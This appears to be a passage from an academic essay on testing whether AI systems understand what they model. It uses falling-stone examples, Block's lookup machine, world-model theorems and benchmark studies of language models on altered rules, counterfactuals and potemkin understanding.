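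These lengths are very hard to calculate for a neural network. As a rough substitute, Freeborn suggests checking whether the effective description of the system grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as a table does. A system with a separate mechanism for each planet would do badly on this check. But a compact mechanism can still be the wrong one. Freeborn notes that an image classifier that relies on the background of a picture has also compressed its training data, and it will fail when the backgrounds change.

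### Testing the explanation

Hills expects a person who understands something to explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusions from it. Strevens's biology student might recite the definition of "effective population" without knowing how to use it. In the *explanation test*, we therefore ask the system for an explanation and compare it with how the system applies the idea and how it reached its answer. If the system says that mass makes no difference and then predicts that the heavier stone will land first, it fails. If it says that it used the Moon's gravity, changing its internal state for gravity should change the answer.

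That last comparison goes further than most of the philosophical accounts, which rarely require people to describe their own thinking correctly. It is included because a machine may have learned to produce good explanations that are unrelated to its other answers, like the pupil who memorised the explanation about the Moon.

A pass doesn't show that the explanation is true, since a consistent believer in phlogiston would pass. A failure is not conclusive either, because someone like the mechanic can predict well how an engine will behave but explain it badly.

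The six tests mostly cover using explanations and leave at least one gap, because none of them checks whether a system can reject a bad explanation in favour of a better one. This ability is central to the account of Khalifa and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of reasoning that philosophers connect with understanding: thinking up explanations, evaluating them, and using them to work out what would have happened under different conditions.

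### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The table shows how the two programs from section 1 do on these tests if LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds on Earth and the user of EQUATION can enter g as well as the time.

| Test | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| What-if | Fails. It has no entry for the Moon, or for 2.5 seconds | Passes for changes of time and gravity. Fails if someone attaches a parachute |
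| Same-situation | Fails. It can't tell the Moon from Earth | Passes in part. It tells the Moon from Earth, but not a feather from a hammer in air |
| Inner-variables | Mostly fails. It stores times and distances, but nothing for gravity | Passes for time, gravity and distance. It has nothing for air |
| Causal-use | Fails. There is no g to overwrite, and overwriting an entry changes only that answer | Passes. Changing g from 9.8 to 1.62 changes the 3-second answer from 44.1 metres to 7.3 |
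| Generality | Fails. Each new answer needs a new entry | Passes. One formula covers every time and every planet, if we ignore air |
| Explanation | No result, because it gives no explanations | No result, for the same reason |

EQUATION does far better than LOOK-UP on these six tests, although it scored lower on the original test. None of the six measures plain accuracy in familiar conditions, which is LOOK-UP's strength.

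For EQUATION, the what-if and causal-use tests are nearly the same, because entering a value for g is almost the same operation as overwriting g. The tests are very different for a language model, where we would change the conditions by writing a sentence and change the internal state by altering activations. The model could respond correctly to one change and not to the other.

The last row matters a good deal to Hills and very little to Wilkenfeld. Combining the six results into one score would hide that disagreement, so it seems better to report each result separately.

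### Earlier proposals

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn et al., 2022) proposes a test in which a machine teaches a scientific theory to a human student and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can't find a difference in quality between their explanations, the machine counts as having scientific understanding.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) object that a machine could fail this test because its student is a bad learner, or pass because teacher and student are equally wrong. They propose testing the student before and after the lessons, and testing the teacher separately.

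De Regt is one of these critics, and they treat understanding as an ability. The benchmark they propose has three levels of question:

- *What-questions* are about facts, such as the charge of the electron.
- *Why-questions* call for explanations. Some involve a contrast (why did patient A get better with the treatment rather than patient B?) and some a resemblance (why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?).
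- *W-questions* are what-if questions. Some change a quantity in the model, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight on it. Others bring in something from outside, such as the spring breaking.

Experts in each field would write the questions and limit how easily the answers could be found online. A system's score would depend on how many questions it got right, with some counting more than others. In November 2025, de Regt was exploring how people and machines might share a measure of understanding, according to Middlebrooks's *Does AI understand what it produces?*

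The w-questions amount to the what-if test, and the why-questions cover part of the explanation test. Barman and colleagues expect anyone who can answer w-questions to be able to answer why-questions as well. The example of the mechanic suggests otherwise, which is another reason to report the results of the two tests separately.

They deliberately leave out internal tests, arguing that we rarely inspect the mechanism when we examine students and that different kinds of agent could understand through different mechanisms. That seems right, but the internal tests in the list don't require a humanlike mechanism, only that something in the system represents gravity and affects the system's answers as gravity affects the fall.

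Evidence about internal processes can also help when behaviour fits more than one theory. Khalifa and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which people did about equally well on logical arguments with and without meaningful content, but used different brain regions for the two. Researchers could not have found this difference from the answers alone, though psychologists dispute what it shows about reasoning.

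Chen and colleagues build their advice about naming the system and the target into a five-step procedure for judging claims about understanding. For EQUATION, it could go like this:

1. Specify the system: the program, with a user who enters g and the time.
2. Specify the target: falling objects.
3. Choose a notion of understanding, which can rest on internal models, on abilities or on both, and decide whether history or conscious experience matters too: here, an internal model alone.
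4. Check that the evidence fits the notion and the claim, and narrow the claim if necessary: the program has nothing for air, so the target shrinks to objects falling in a vacuum.
5. Make the claim: EQUATION understands, to some degree, how objects fall in a vacuum.

The six tests provide evidence for the fourth step, but they can't settle the choice in the third. Chen and colleagues warn against simply building a benchmark for each account, because a benchmark score could constitute understanding only if understanding is an ability.

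Freeborn's proposal comes closest to the list. A system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate model of the target, tracks the property without memorising it, has stable connections between the model and the target, and can derive predictions from the model. Its understanding is better when it captures the target's structure more compactly and its predictions hold over a wider range of changes. A pure lookup table is at the bottom of this scale. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had excellent records of past planetary positions but could predict others only by interpolating between them, is a little higher. Kepler, who derived the positions from ellipses, is higher still.

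This combines the same-situation, inner-variables and generality tests into one scale. The scale has no real counterpart to the causal-use test, because Freeborn leaves causal understanding for later work, or to the explanation test, because Freeborn allows for tacit understanding that a system cannot put into words.

### What a tester has to decide first

Whoever runs these tests has to choose which variables and which changes count. Dellsén points out that in almost any setting, a person doesn't understand the 2016 US presidential election any better for knowing that it did not depend on the number of grains of sand on an island in the Maldives. Freeborn similarly accepts that our interests determine which changes are irrelevant. A change of lighting shouldn't affect a program that recognises animals, but it should affect one that estimates the time of day.

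A test about falling stones could vary the planet, the height, the mass or the air, or have something catch the stone halfway down. Passing is more impressive when the test covers a wider range of changes, but no theory covers every change, and even Newton's laws fail at speeds close to that of light. If we choose the range after seeing the results, we can make almost any system pass or fail.

The tester also has to decide what score is enough. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. In a classroom, the child counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. In a university seminar, the child might not, and a student who does well in the seminar might not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists. The standard has risen each time, though nobody has lost any understanding. Wei builds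 a logic with numbered standards, in which Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true, and ideal understanding means meeting all of them. The logic doesn't determine the standards, so someone has to set them for each use.

It is best to set the tests before the results come in. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) describes how chess served as a test of machine understanding for nearly 50 years, until researchers abandoned it for harder tasks. Abandoning a test can be reasonable if it turns out to have measured something other than understanding, but a machine's passing it is not enough to show this. It also helps to give people the same questions as the machines. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's complaint that researchers often compare machines with an idealised human who makes no mistakes.

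A single score can also be misleading, because systems with the same score can make different kinds of errors. EQUATION's errors could all come from leaving out air resistance. A system with the same score but no pattern to its errors would be much harder to credit with understanding.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether to count written reasoning and tools as part of the system. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some can use a calculator or search the web. Barman and colleagues let a system look things up in outside sources. Strevens is stricter about people. He allows instruments to contribute to a person's grasp, but not help from other agents, so someone who recognises trilobites only by their labels gets no credit. Freeborn would count the steps that connect a model to its target as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance, run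 automatically and are part of how the system normally works.

By that standard, a model's own written reasoning should usually count, but coaching from a person should not. A calculator could count, depending on what the model uses it for. If the model chooses the formula and the value of g and uses the calculator only to multiply, it has done the part that matters most for understanding. If a search engine returns a page containing the answer, we learn little about the model from the what-if test.

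When a model writes out its reasoning, the values of variables such as g may be in the text as well as in its activations. We can run the causal-use test by changing "1.62" to "9.8" in the written steps and checking whether the final answer changes to 44.1 metres.

### Does a test only redefine the word?

A sceptic could say that these tests replace understanding with something easier to measure. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, makes the related objection that if we define reasoning as doing well on reasoning tests, we can't explain a system's success on them by saying that it can reason. Roitblat compares this to electrical resistance. A wire's resistance is defined as the voltage across it divided by the current through it, so we can't explain the voltage by citing the resistance. We have to explain it by describing how electrons collide with atoms. Roitblat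 also imagines two people who pass the bar exam with the same results, although one studied law and the other memorised the answers without knowing the law.

This is a good objection to anyone who *defines* understanding as passing a test. It has less force against Barman and colleagues, even though they take understanding to be an ability, because an ability extends beyond the questions on a test and a score is only a sample of it. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers generally treat benchmarks this way, attributing to a system a more general ability than answering those particular questions.

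A test can be evidence of something without defining it. A doctor treats a high temperature as evidence of infection, but can later discover that the patient had heatstroke. Similarly, we can conclude that a system understands because it passed the what-if test, then withdraw that conclusion on discovering that it passed because its training data contained the answers. We would have no reason to withdraw it if "understanding" just meant passing the test, because the system did pass.

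But a test result is evidence of understanding only if we have a reason to connect the two. When a law student passes the bar exam, we have such a reason, because we know a lot about how people pass it, and they normally do so by learning some law. We know much less about how machines pass it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) accordingly warns that tests suitable for people may not be suitable for machines.

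Using several tests reduces this problem, because a system that passes one for the wrong reason will often fail another. A system that has memorised answers can pass the what-if test but not the generality test, and one that holds information it never uses can pass the inner-variables test but not the causal-use test. Even all six tests together will not persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience, since the results could be the same with or without it.

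## Can answers alone show understanding?

The what-if and same-situation tests need only a system's answers. The inner-variables and causal-use tests need access to the system's internals. Getting that access takes a lot of work, and many companies don't give it to outsiders. If answers were enough to show understanding, we could skip these harder tests.

Whether answers alone can show understanding depends partly on what we take understanding to be. On an *ability-based* view, a system understands something if it can do the right things with it, such as predict, explain and solve problems, however it does them. On a *model-based* view, a system understands something if it has the right internal structure, such as an accurate representation of what depends on what. Chen and colleagues, who use these labels, give three precedents for the ability-based view. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the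 meaning of a word is its use. Some behaviourists held that mental states are just tendencies to behave in certain ways. Alan Turing proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by whether an interrogator can tell its typed replies from a person's. Of the philosophers in section 2, Hills and de Regt are closer to the ability-based view and Dellsén to the model-based one, while Wilkenfeld combines the two.

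### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1956.) Programmers would first write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would find one that begins exactly as the present conversation has begun and type the next line. When the interrogator answered, it would search again. Every reply would be one that a sensible person could have given, even though the machine never works anything out.

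Block concludes that the machine is not intelligent even though it behaves just like something that is, so intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone. The same argument applies to understanding. On an ability-based view, what is wrong with LOOK-UP can be explained by the questions it can't answer, but there are no such questions for Block's machine.

One reply is that nobody could build a complete table of responses to every possible conversation. If the interrogator had only ten sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 100 turns could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't help someone who defines understanding as behaviour, because a definition should also give the right result for imaginary cases. But if we treat behaviour only as evidence of understanding, the reply helps a good deal. A real system that copes with 100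 turns of conversation can't be using a complete table, so it must produce its replies in some shorter way. That still leaves many possibilities, including thousands of narrow rules that each work for one kind of question.

Real tests are also much shorter than Block's, and a finite set of scores is compatible with many different abilities. Suppose a system correctly answers how far a stone falls in 1, 2 and 3 seconds. It might be computing 4.9 × t², or it might be computing 4.9 × t² + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), which gives the same three answers but is 6 metres too high at 4 seconds. A fourth question would expose the error, but for any finite list of questions, some other formula gives all the right answers and is wrong elsewhere. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason for looking inside the system, since we can learn from its mechanism how it would handle cases nobody has tried.

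### An inside that does nothing

Looking inside a system can also mislead, because an internal structure that never guides what the system does is not understanding. The person in section 3 who misapplies Newton's law illustrates this. A *world model*, in the sense used here, must therefore both preserve the states and relations of some domain and guide the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ask whether the second requirement implicitly requires an ability. It probably does, which suggests that few people hold a purely model-based view of understanding.

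Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal readings are too fragile to establish what state a language model is in unless we ground them in its behaviour. They criticise studies that look inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions. To find beliefs, researchers often train a probe to separate true sentences from false ones. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Later probes do better, but Friedman and Duede argue that most of the true sentences in a training set are probably also widely believed by experts, so a probe's success doesn't show which of the two properties it detects.

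They also doubt that probes can separate belief from what philosophers call *acceptance*. A barrister may take her client's innocence for granted throughout a trial without believing in it, and she will say much the same things in court whether or not she believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. We could therefore test her by changing the evidence or the stakes, for instance by asking whether she would lend him her car. Both belief and acceptance influence what a person says, so finding an internal state that influences a model's output does not show which of the two it is.

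Friedman and Duede draw a parallel from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field around their bodies, and when two fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish catch prey, they later learned that such whole-body signals occur mainly in communication, and that prey produces much more local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

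This is a good argument against interpreting internal states without studying behaviour, but not for studying behaviour alone. The fish researchers found the filter by looking inside again with a better idea of what to look for. Friedman and Duede accept that internal work can produce important results, though they don't expect it to provide even the largest part of the explanation. Researchers can also run a probe in many settings, with different evidence and stakes. The causal-use test already has some of the grounding Friedman and Duede ask for, because it measures an internal state's effect on the answers.

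### How many questions are enough?

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) defend a very pure ability-based view. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its practical effects, and conclude that probing a system's internal state adds nothing useful to what we learn from its answers.

Their definition starts from a *scope*, which is a set of questions together with the probability that each one comes up. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. "I don't know" might score 0 for 1 + 1 and close to 1 for an unsolved problem. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

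- Its average score over the whole scope is at least some passing grade, such as 0.7.
- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is at most some very low limit, such as 0.001.

The second condition is needed because a few bad answers can cast doubt on someone's understanding even when most of their answers are good. A pupil who scores 90% but says that stones on the Moon fall upwards doesn't seem to understand gravity. In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models met the standard only in narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities.

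Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so they use *concentration inequalities*, which limit how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. In the simplest case, a system answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions and none of the answers is ridiculous. If its true rate of ridiculous answers were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. For r = 0.003, this is about 0.05, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Meeting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with none ridiculous, and 10,000 such answers would lower the bound to 0.03%.

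The passing grade is easier to check. If a system averages 0.9 on 100 questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average is at least 0.81. Ruling out rare absurd answers is more expensive. Paying people $10 per answer to grade 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations to reduce the number of questions a test needs. If half of the scope is multiplication and the system states a correct procedure for multiplying, we can give it credit for that half and sample questions only from the rest. They acknowledge that this assumes the system really used the procedure it stated and would apply it to every similar question. The first assumption is about what happened inside the system, so to check it we would have to look inside or go back to asking more questions. The second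 can fail for language models, which sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it (section 5 has examples).

The 95% also applies only to the scope as the tester has weighted it. If one question in 5,000 is about the Moon, a system that gives ridiculous answers to all of those questions but no others has a rate of 0.02%, well under the 0.1% limit. A tester who cares about the Moon has to give it more weight, which requires knowing beforehand which changes matter.

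Looking inside a system also seems to add something, even by Peirce's standard of practical effects. Anyone who inspects LOOK-UP's table can predict that it will fail when asked about 2.5 seconds, and being able to predict this is a practical effect.

### Agents that cope with interventions

Two theorems connect a system's behaviour with what it must have learned. In both, an *agent* is any system that makes decisions, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to make them.

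Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The world is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. Someone then intervenes on it, for example by fixing one variable or choosing at random between two changes. We tell the agent what the intervention is, but not its effects. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's expected score.

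The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret under every intervention of this kind, on any of the variables. It also assumes that the decision doesn't alter the variables that affect the score, and that the best decision depends on what the world is like. Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the scoring rule can use the agent's decisions to work out the causal arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence the score, except in very finely tuned worlds. The result is exact when regret is zero. When regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

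The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a water tank is full and gets one point if it is right. We want to find p, the probability that the tank fills when someone opens a valve. We tell the agent that we will open the valve with probability q and otherwise drain the tank. The tank is then full with probability q × p, so the agent should bet on "full" only if q × p is more than one half. We raise q step by step. If the agent switches to "full" at q = 0.625, then 0.625 × p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. (If it never switches, p is at most one half, and we can find it by filling the tank instead of draining it.) Then we repeat this with the valve closed. If we get 0.1 this time, the valve affects the tank.

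An agent that had learned only a correlation, such as the one between the balance's needle and the fall, would lose points under some of these interventions.

Richens and Everitt apply the result to the common worry that AI lets us solve problems without understanding them. For example, AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins accurately, but other researchers found that it did not improve our understanding of how proteins fold. Richens and Everitt reply that if a system is capable and robust enough, we can always extract a causal model from it. This is true only of systems that can handle an enormous range of interventions, far more than any benchmark covers.

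### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions change the world. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that don't change over time. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must be competent at all of these goals, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices, we can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

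|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose P is 0.8 and the agent does at least 80% as well as a perfect one (δ = 0.2). If it can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.063. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is off by at most 0.02.

The proof estimates a probability from an agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.8, and the door then swings shut. The robot has to press a button and then push the door ten times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 7, red is better, with a 0.68 probability of success. When r is 8, blue is better, with a 0.62 probability of success. A perfect agent therefore switches from red to blue when r reaches 8, and it would switch there only if the probability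 of a push opening the door were between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred pushes, this range is only about 0.01 wide. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less certain.

Long goals are essential here. A robot that only has to get the door open on its next move needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can be perfect for such immediate goals and reveal nothing about the probabilities.

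No real agent is competent at every long goal, so they also tested the method on agents that break this assumption, trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still close on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the world's state.

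### What the theorems leave open

"World model" has many meanings, and according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term for the estimated probabilities. They show that an agent's policy carries enough information for someone else to calculate them. They also say this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The agent may have no separate internal state that stands for P.

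The model also doesn't have to be compact. A list of eleven first moves, one for each r from 0 to 10, plus the instruction to keep pushing, would handle the goals about the door perfectly, and we could estimate P from the list in the same way. The theorems show that a table good enough to pass must contain information about the world, but this information can be spread across separate entries, so the theorems don't refute Block. Size is again a problem for a complete table because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with n.

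The theorems also don't cover counterfactuals about single past events. Suppose that in one hospital, half of the patients will recover and half won't, whatever the doctors do. In a second hospital, half recover only if the doctors treat them, and the other half only if the doctors don't. Nobody can tell the two kinds of patient apart in advance. Half recover in both hospitals whether the doctors treat everyone or no one. But a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it in the first hospital and not in the second. An agent could make the best possible decisions in both hospitals without its choices showing which one it was in. Richens and colleagues say that simulating counterfactuals requires additional assumptions about structure.

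We can infer less about causes from the 2025 theorem than from the 2024 one. If two variables change in the same step, as gravity and the balance reading do when we carry the balance to the Moon, we generally can't tell from the estimated probabilities which depends on which. An agent that copes with interventions on both must have that information. An agent with a good model may also plan badly, in which case a probe may find knowledge that its choices don't reveal.

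Answers can show how reliable a system is within a stated scope. If the system answers correctly across a wide enough range of interventions, they can also show that it has learned something about what depends on what. On an ability-based view of understanding, there may be nothing more to establish. But we can't tell from answers alone whether a system that is right about falling stones on Earth, the Moon and Mars has one formula or three separate tables, and so whether it will be right about Jupiter's moon Europa.

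## Do language models cope when conditions are changed?

A language model's right answer to a question about Europa would tell us little, because Europa's gravity is in standard astronomy references and someone may already have published the calculation. Researchers often instead pick a task that models do well, change a rule that holds in nearly all the training text, and see whether the answers change as they should.

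### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conditions of 11 tasks. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes straight after 8. To add 25 and 16 in base 9, we add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two. We write down the 2, carry the 1, and get 42. In base 10 the same procedure gives 41. Anyone who understands carrying can do both, though probably not equally fast.

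GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 100% of the sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When told to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%. It could say which number comes next in base 9 90% of the time, so it hadn't just overlooked the change of base. It also did much better in base 8 (82.3%) than in base 9, presumably because programmers sometimes use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. A general mechanism for carrying should work equally well in both.

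The chess results were similar. GPT-4 had to say whether a four-move opening was legal, and with step-by-step reasoning it was right 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

However, GPT-4 wasn't only reciting. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88.4%. It also did better than chance on most tasks under the altered rules, and the models that were best at the normal tasks were usually best at the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite, in varying proportions.

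GPT-4 is now an old model, but smaller models still had this trouble in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave contrary-to-fact rules to two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, that had learned to reason by trial and error. Their accuracy fell from 74.8% and 64.2% to 41.2% and 36.0%, and their written reasoning tended to return to the facts they had memorised. (Section 7 describes a model that had similar trouble when researchers added detours to taxi routes.)

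*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested more recent models with a milder change, which replaces words but keeps the facts the same. In one version of a problem, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is a parent of Eric, and the model has to work out that Julia is Eric's aunt. In the other version, the prompt defines "wug" as being siblings and "nuk" as being a parent, then gives the same facts using those words. There are 500 such pairs. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the models answered at once and when they had a budget of 512 tokens for reasoning.

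| Model | At once, familiar words | At once, made-up words | With reasoning, familiar words | With reasoning, made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent. All four models immediately answered that Adam is Iris's son-in-law. When the problem used made-up words, three said Adam was Iris's husband and the fourth said he was her brother-in-law.

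Some of these gaps need qualifying. Qwen3.8-27B often gave a word, such as "sister", that wasn't on the list of accepted answers, and Pashby counted these as wrong. The model did this more than twice as often with the made-up words, so part of its gap may come from choosing the wrong label for a relation it had worked out correctly. Most of the points Qwen3.8-Max lost were on problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those problems, its gap is only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

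When the models can write out their reasoning, the gap almost disappears in all four. The gap also depends on how the question is asked. In a follow-up that added irrelevant families to each problem, listing the 15 accepted answers in the prompt cut Gemma 4 31B's gap from 35.6 points to 4.0. So these models can evidently combine the relations, but not always when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Whether they pass depends on whether we count a model's written reasoning as part of the system. If we do, as we suggested in section 3 we usually should, both Gemma models pass easily. Without written reasoning, all four models do worse than they should, though Qwen3.8-Max only slightly.

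### Questions about causes

Other researchers have tested formal causal reasoning directly, as in the CLadder benchmark (2023). CounterBench (2025) found that models did badly on formal counterfactuals.

*CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The variables had letters for names, so general knowledge about rain or smoking was no help. GPT-4 answered 60.5% of the 2,808 questions correctly, and the other five got around 40%, still better than guessing.

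Their criteria come partly from the philosophy of understanding, including work by Grimm and de Regt. One is that a model shouldn't do better on a task than on the simpler tasks it builds on, but most of the models often did. If a pupil could do long division but not subtraction, we would wonder how he was doing the division. Differences in question type may explain part of this result. The 20 tasks use different mixtures of question types, and all six models did much better on yes-or-no questions than on questions that asked them to list things, so a model could score higher on a harder task because its questions were easier.

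Answering a counterfactual question about a particular event takes three steps, which researchers call abduction, intervention and prediction. Suppose a stone falls 7.3 metres in 3 seconds on some unnamed world, and we want to know how far it would have fallen in 6 seconds. First we use the observed fall to work out that gravitational acceleration there must be about 1.62 m/s². Then we change the time to 6 seconds and calculate the new distance, which is about 29 metres.

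*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) poses such questions about short computer programs and grades the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. Models trained on worked solutions followed the three steps on familiar kinds of program, but when abduction became harder, they tended to abandon the steps and evade the counterfactual part of the question. Larger general-purpose models got more of the final answers right but didn't follow the three steps more closely. They may have found another valid method or become better at guessing what the answer should look like, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

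The worst recent result for a strong model comes from Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They added an assumption to the prompt, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) whether one event causes another. When the assumption agreed with common knowledge, such as that excessive rain causes flooding, the models were right at least 90% of the time. Accuracy was between 60% and 75% when the assumption added something new, for example when the models had to assume that excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables and say whether it improves his health. When the assumption contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

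This is a less clear failure of the what-if test than it looks, because the questions are ambiguous. In one example, the model is told that excessive rain makes deserts expand and is then asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is presumably yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but someone could reasonably answer no, because too much water rots a cactus. The prompts also used an odd phrase, whether one event would "logically cause" another, and a language model had generated the chains of events. A score near 50% may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what the question means.

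Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which avoids this problem. After teaching the networks the facts, the researchers trained them further on questions that required combining two facts. Each prompt replaced one fact with a new one. An everyday equivalent is "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" Sometimes the new fact was irrelevant, as in "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The networks quickly learned to repeat whatever the new fact mentioned, which gives "Italy" for the first question and, wrongly, "Canada" for the second. They never became good at ignoring irrelevant changes, an ability that Dellsén considers part of understanding.

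When the researchers instead mixed these questions into the training from the beginning, accuracy approached 100% on every type. A transformer can therefore learn to override one fact and keep the rest, at least for two-step questions. The other networks' errors came from how they were trained.

### Defining a concept and using it

Half of the explanation test, comparing a system's explanation with how it applies the idea, needs only more questions. (The other half needs internal evidence, and section 9 describes a model that gets its own method of addition wrong.)

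An exam covers only a tiny fraction of what someone might be asked about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we trust exams anyway because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 will give the wrong definition and get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so one or two good questions expose the mistake.

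They make this precise by treating an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f. For each relevant piece of text x, such as a definition or an example, f(x) is 1 if the interpretation counts x as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

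if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets the keystones right has the concept right, but this is guaranteed only for interpretations in F_h. If a language model can misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, it can get every keystone right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

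They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had three kinds of task:

- *Classifying*: is this text an example of the concept?
- *Generating*: write an example that also meets some further conditions.
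- *Editing*: change this text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of these that the model got wrong. For classifying, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, because a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A rate of 1 there means the model did no better than chance.

They also measured *incoherence*. Nine models each produced five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate conversation, each model then classified its own texts as examples or non-examples. The incoherence score is the rate at which these classifications contradicted the model's original answers, doubled as before.

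Finally, they devised a test that needs no human graders. When a model answers a question from a standard benchmark correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It then writes a slightly wrong version of each answer, and grades both versions. Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin, and this rate is doubled too. The table shows the averages over all models.

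| Measure | Reported rate | Rate without doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% wrong |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% wrong (never doubled) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% wrong (never doubled) |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 11% contradictions |
| Automatic test | 0.62 | 31% unexpected grades |

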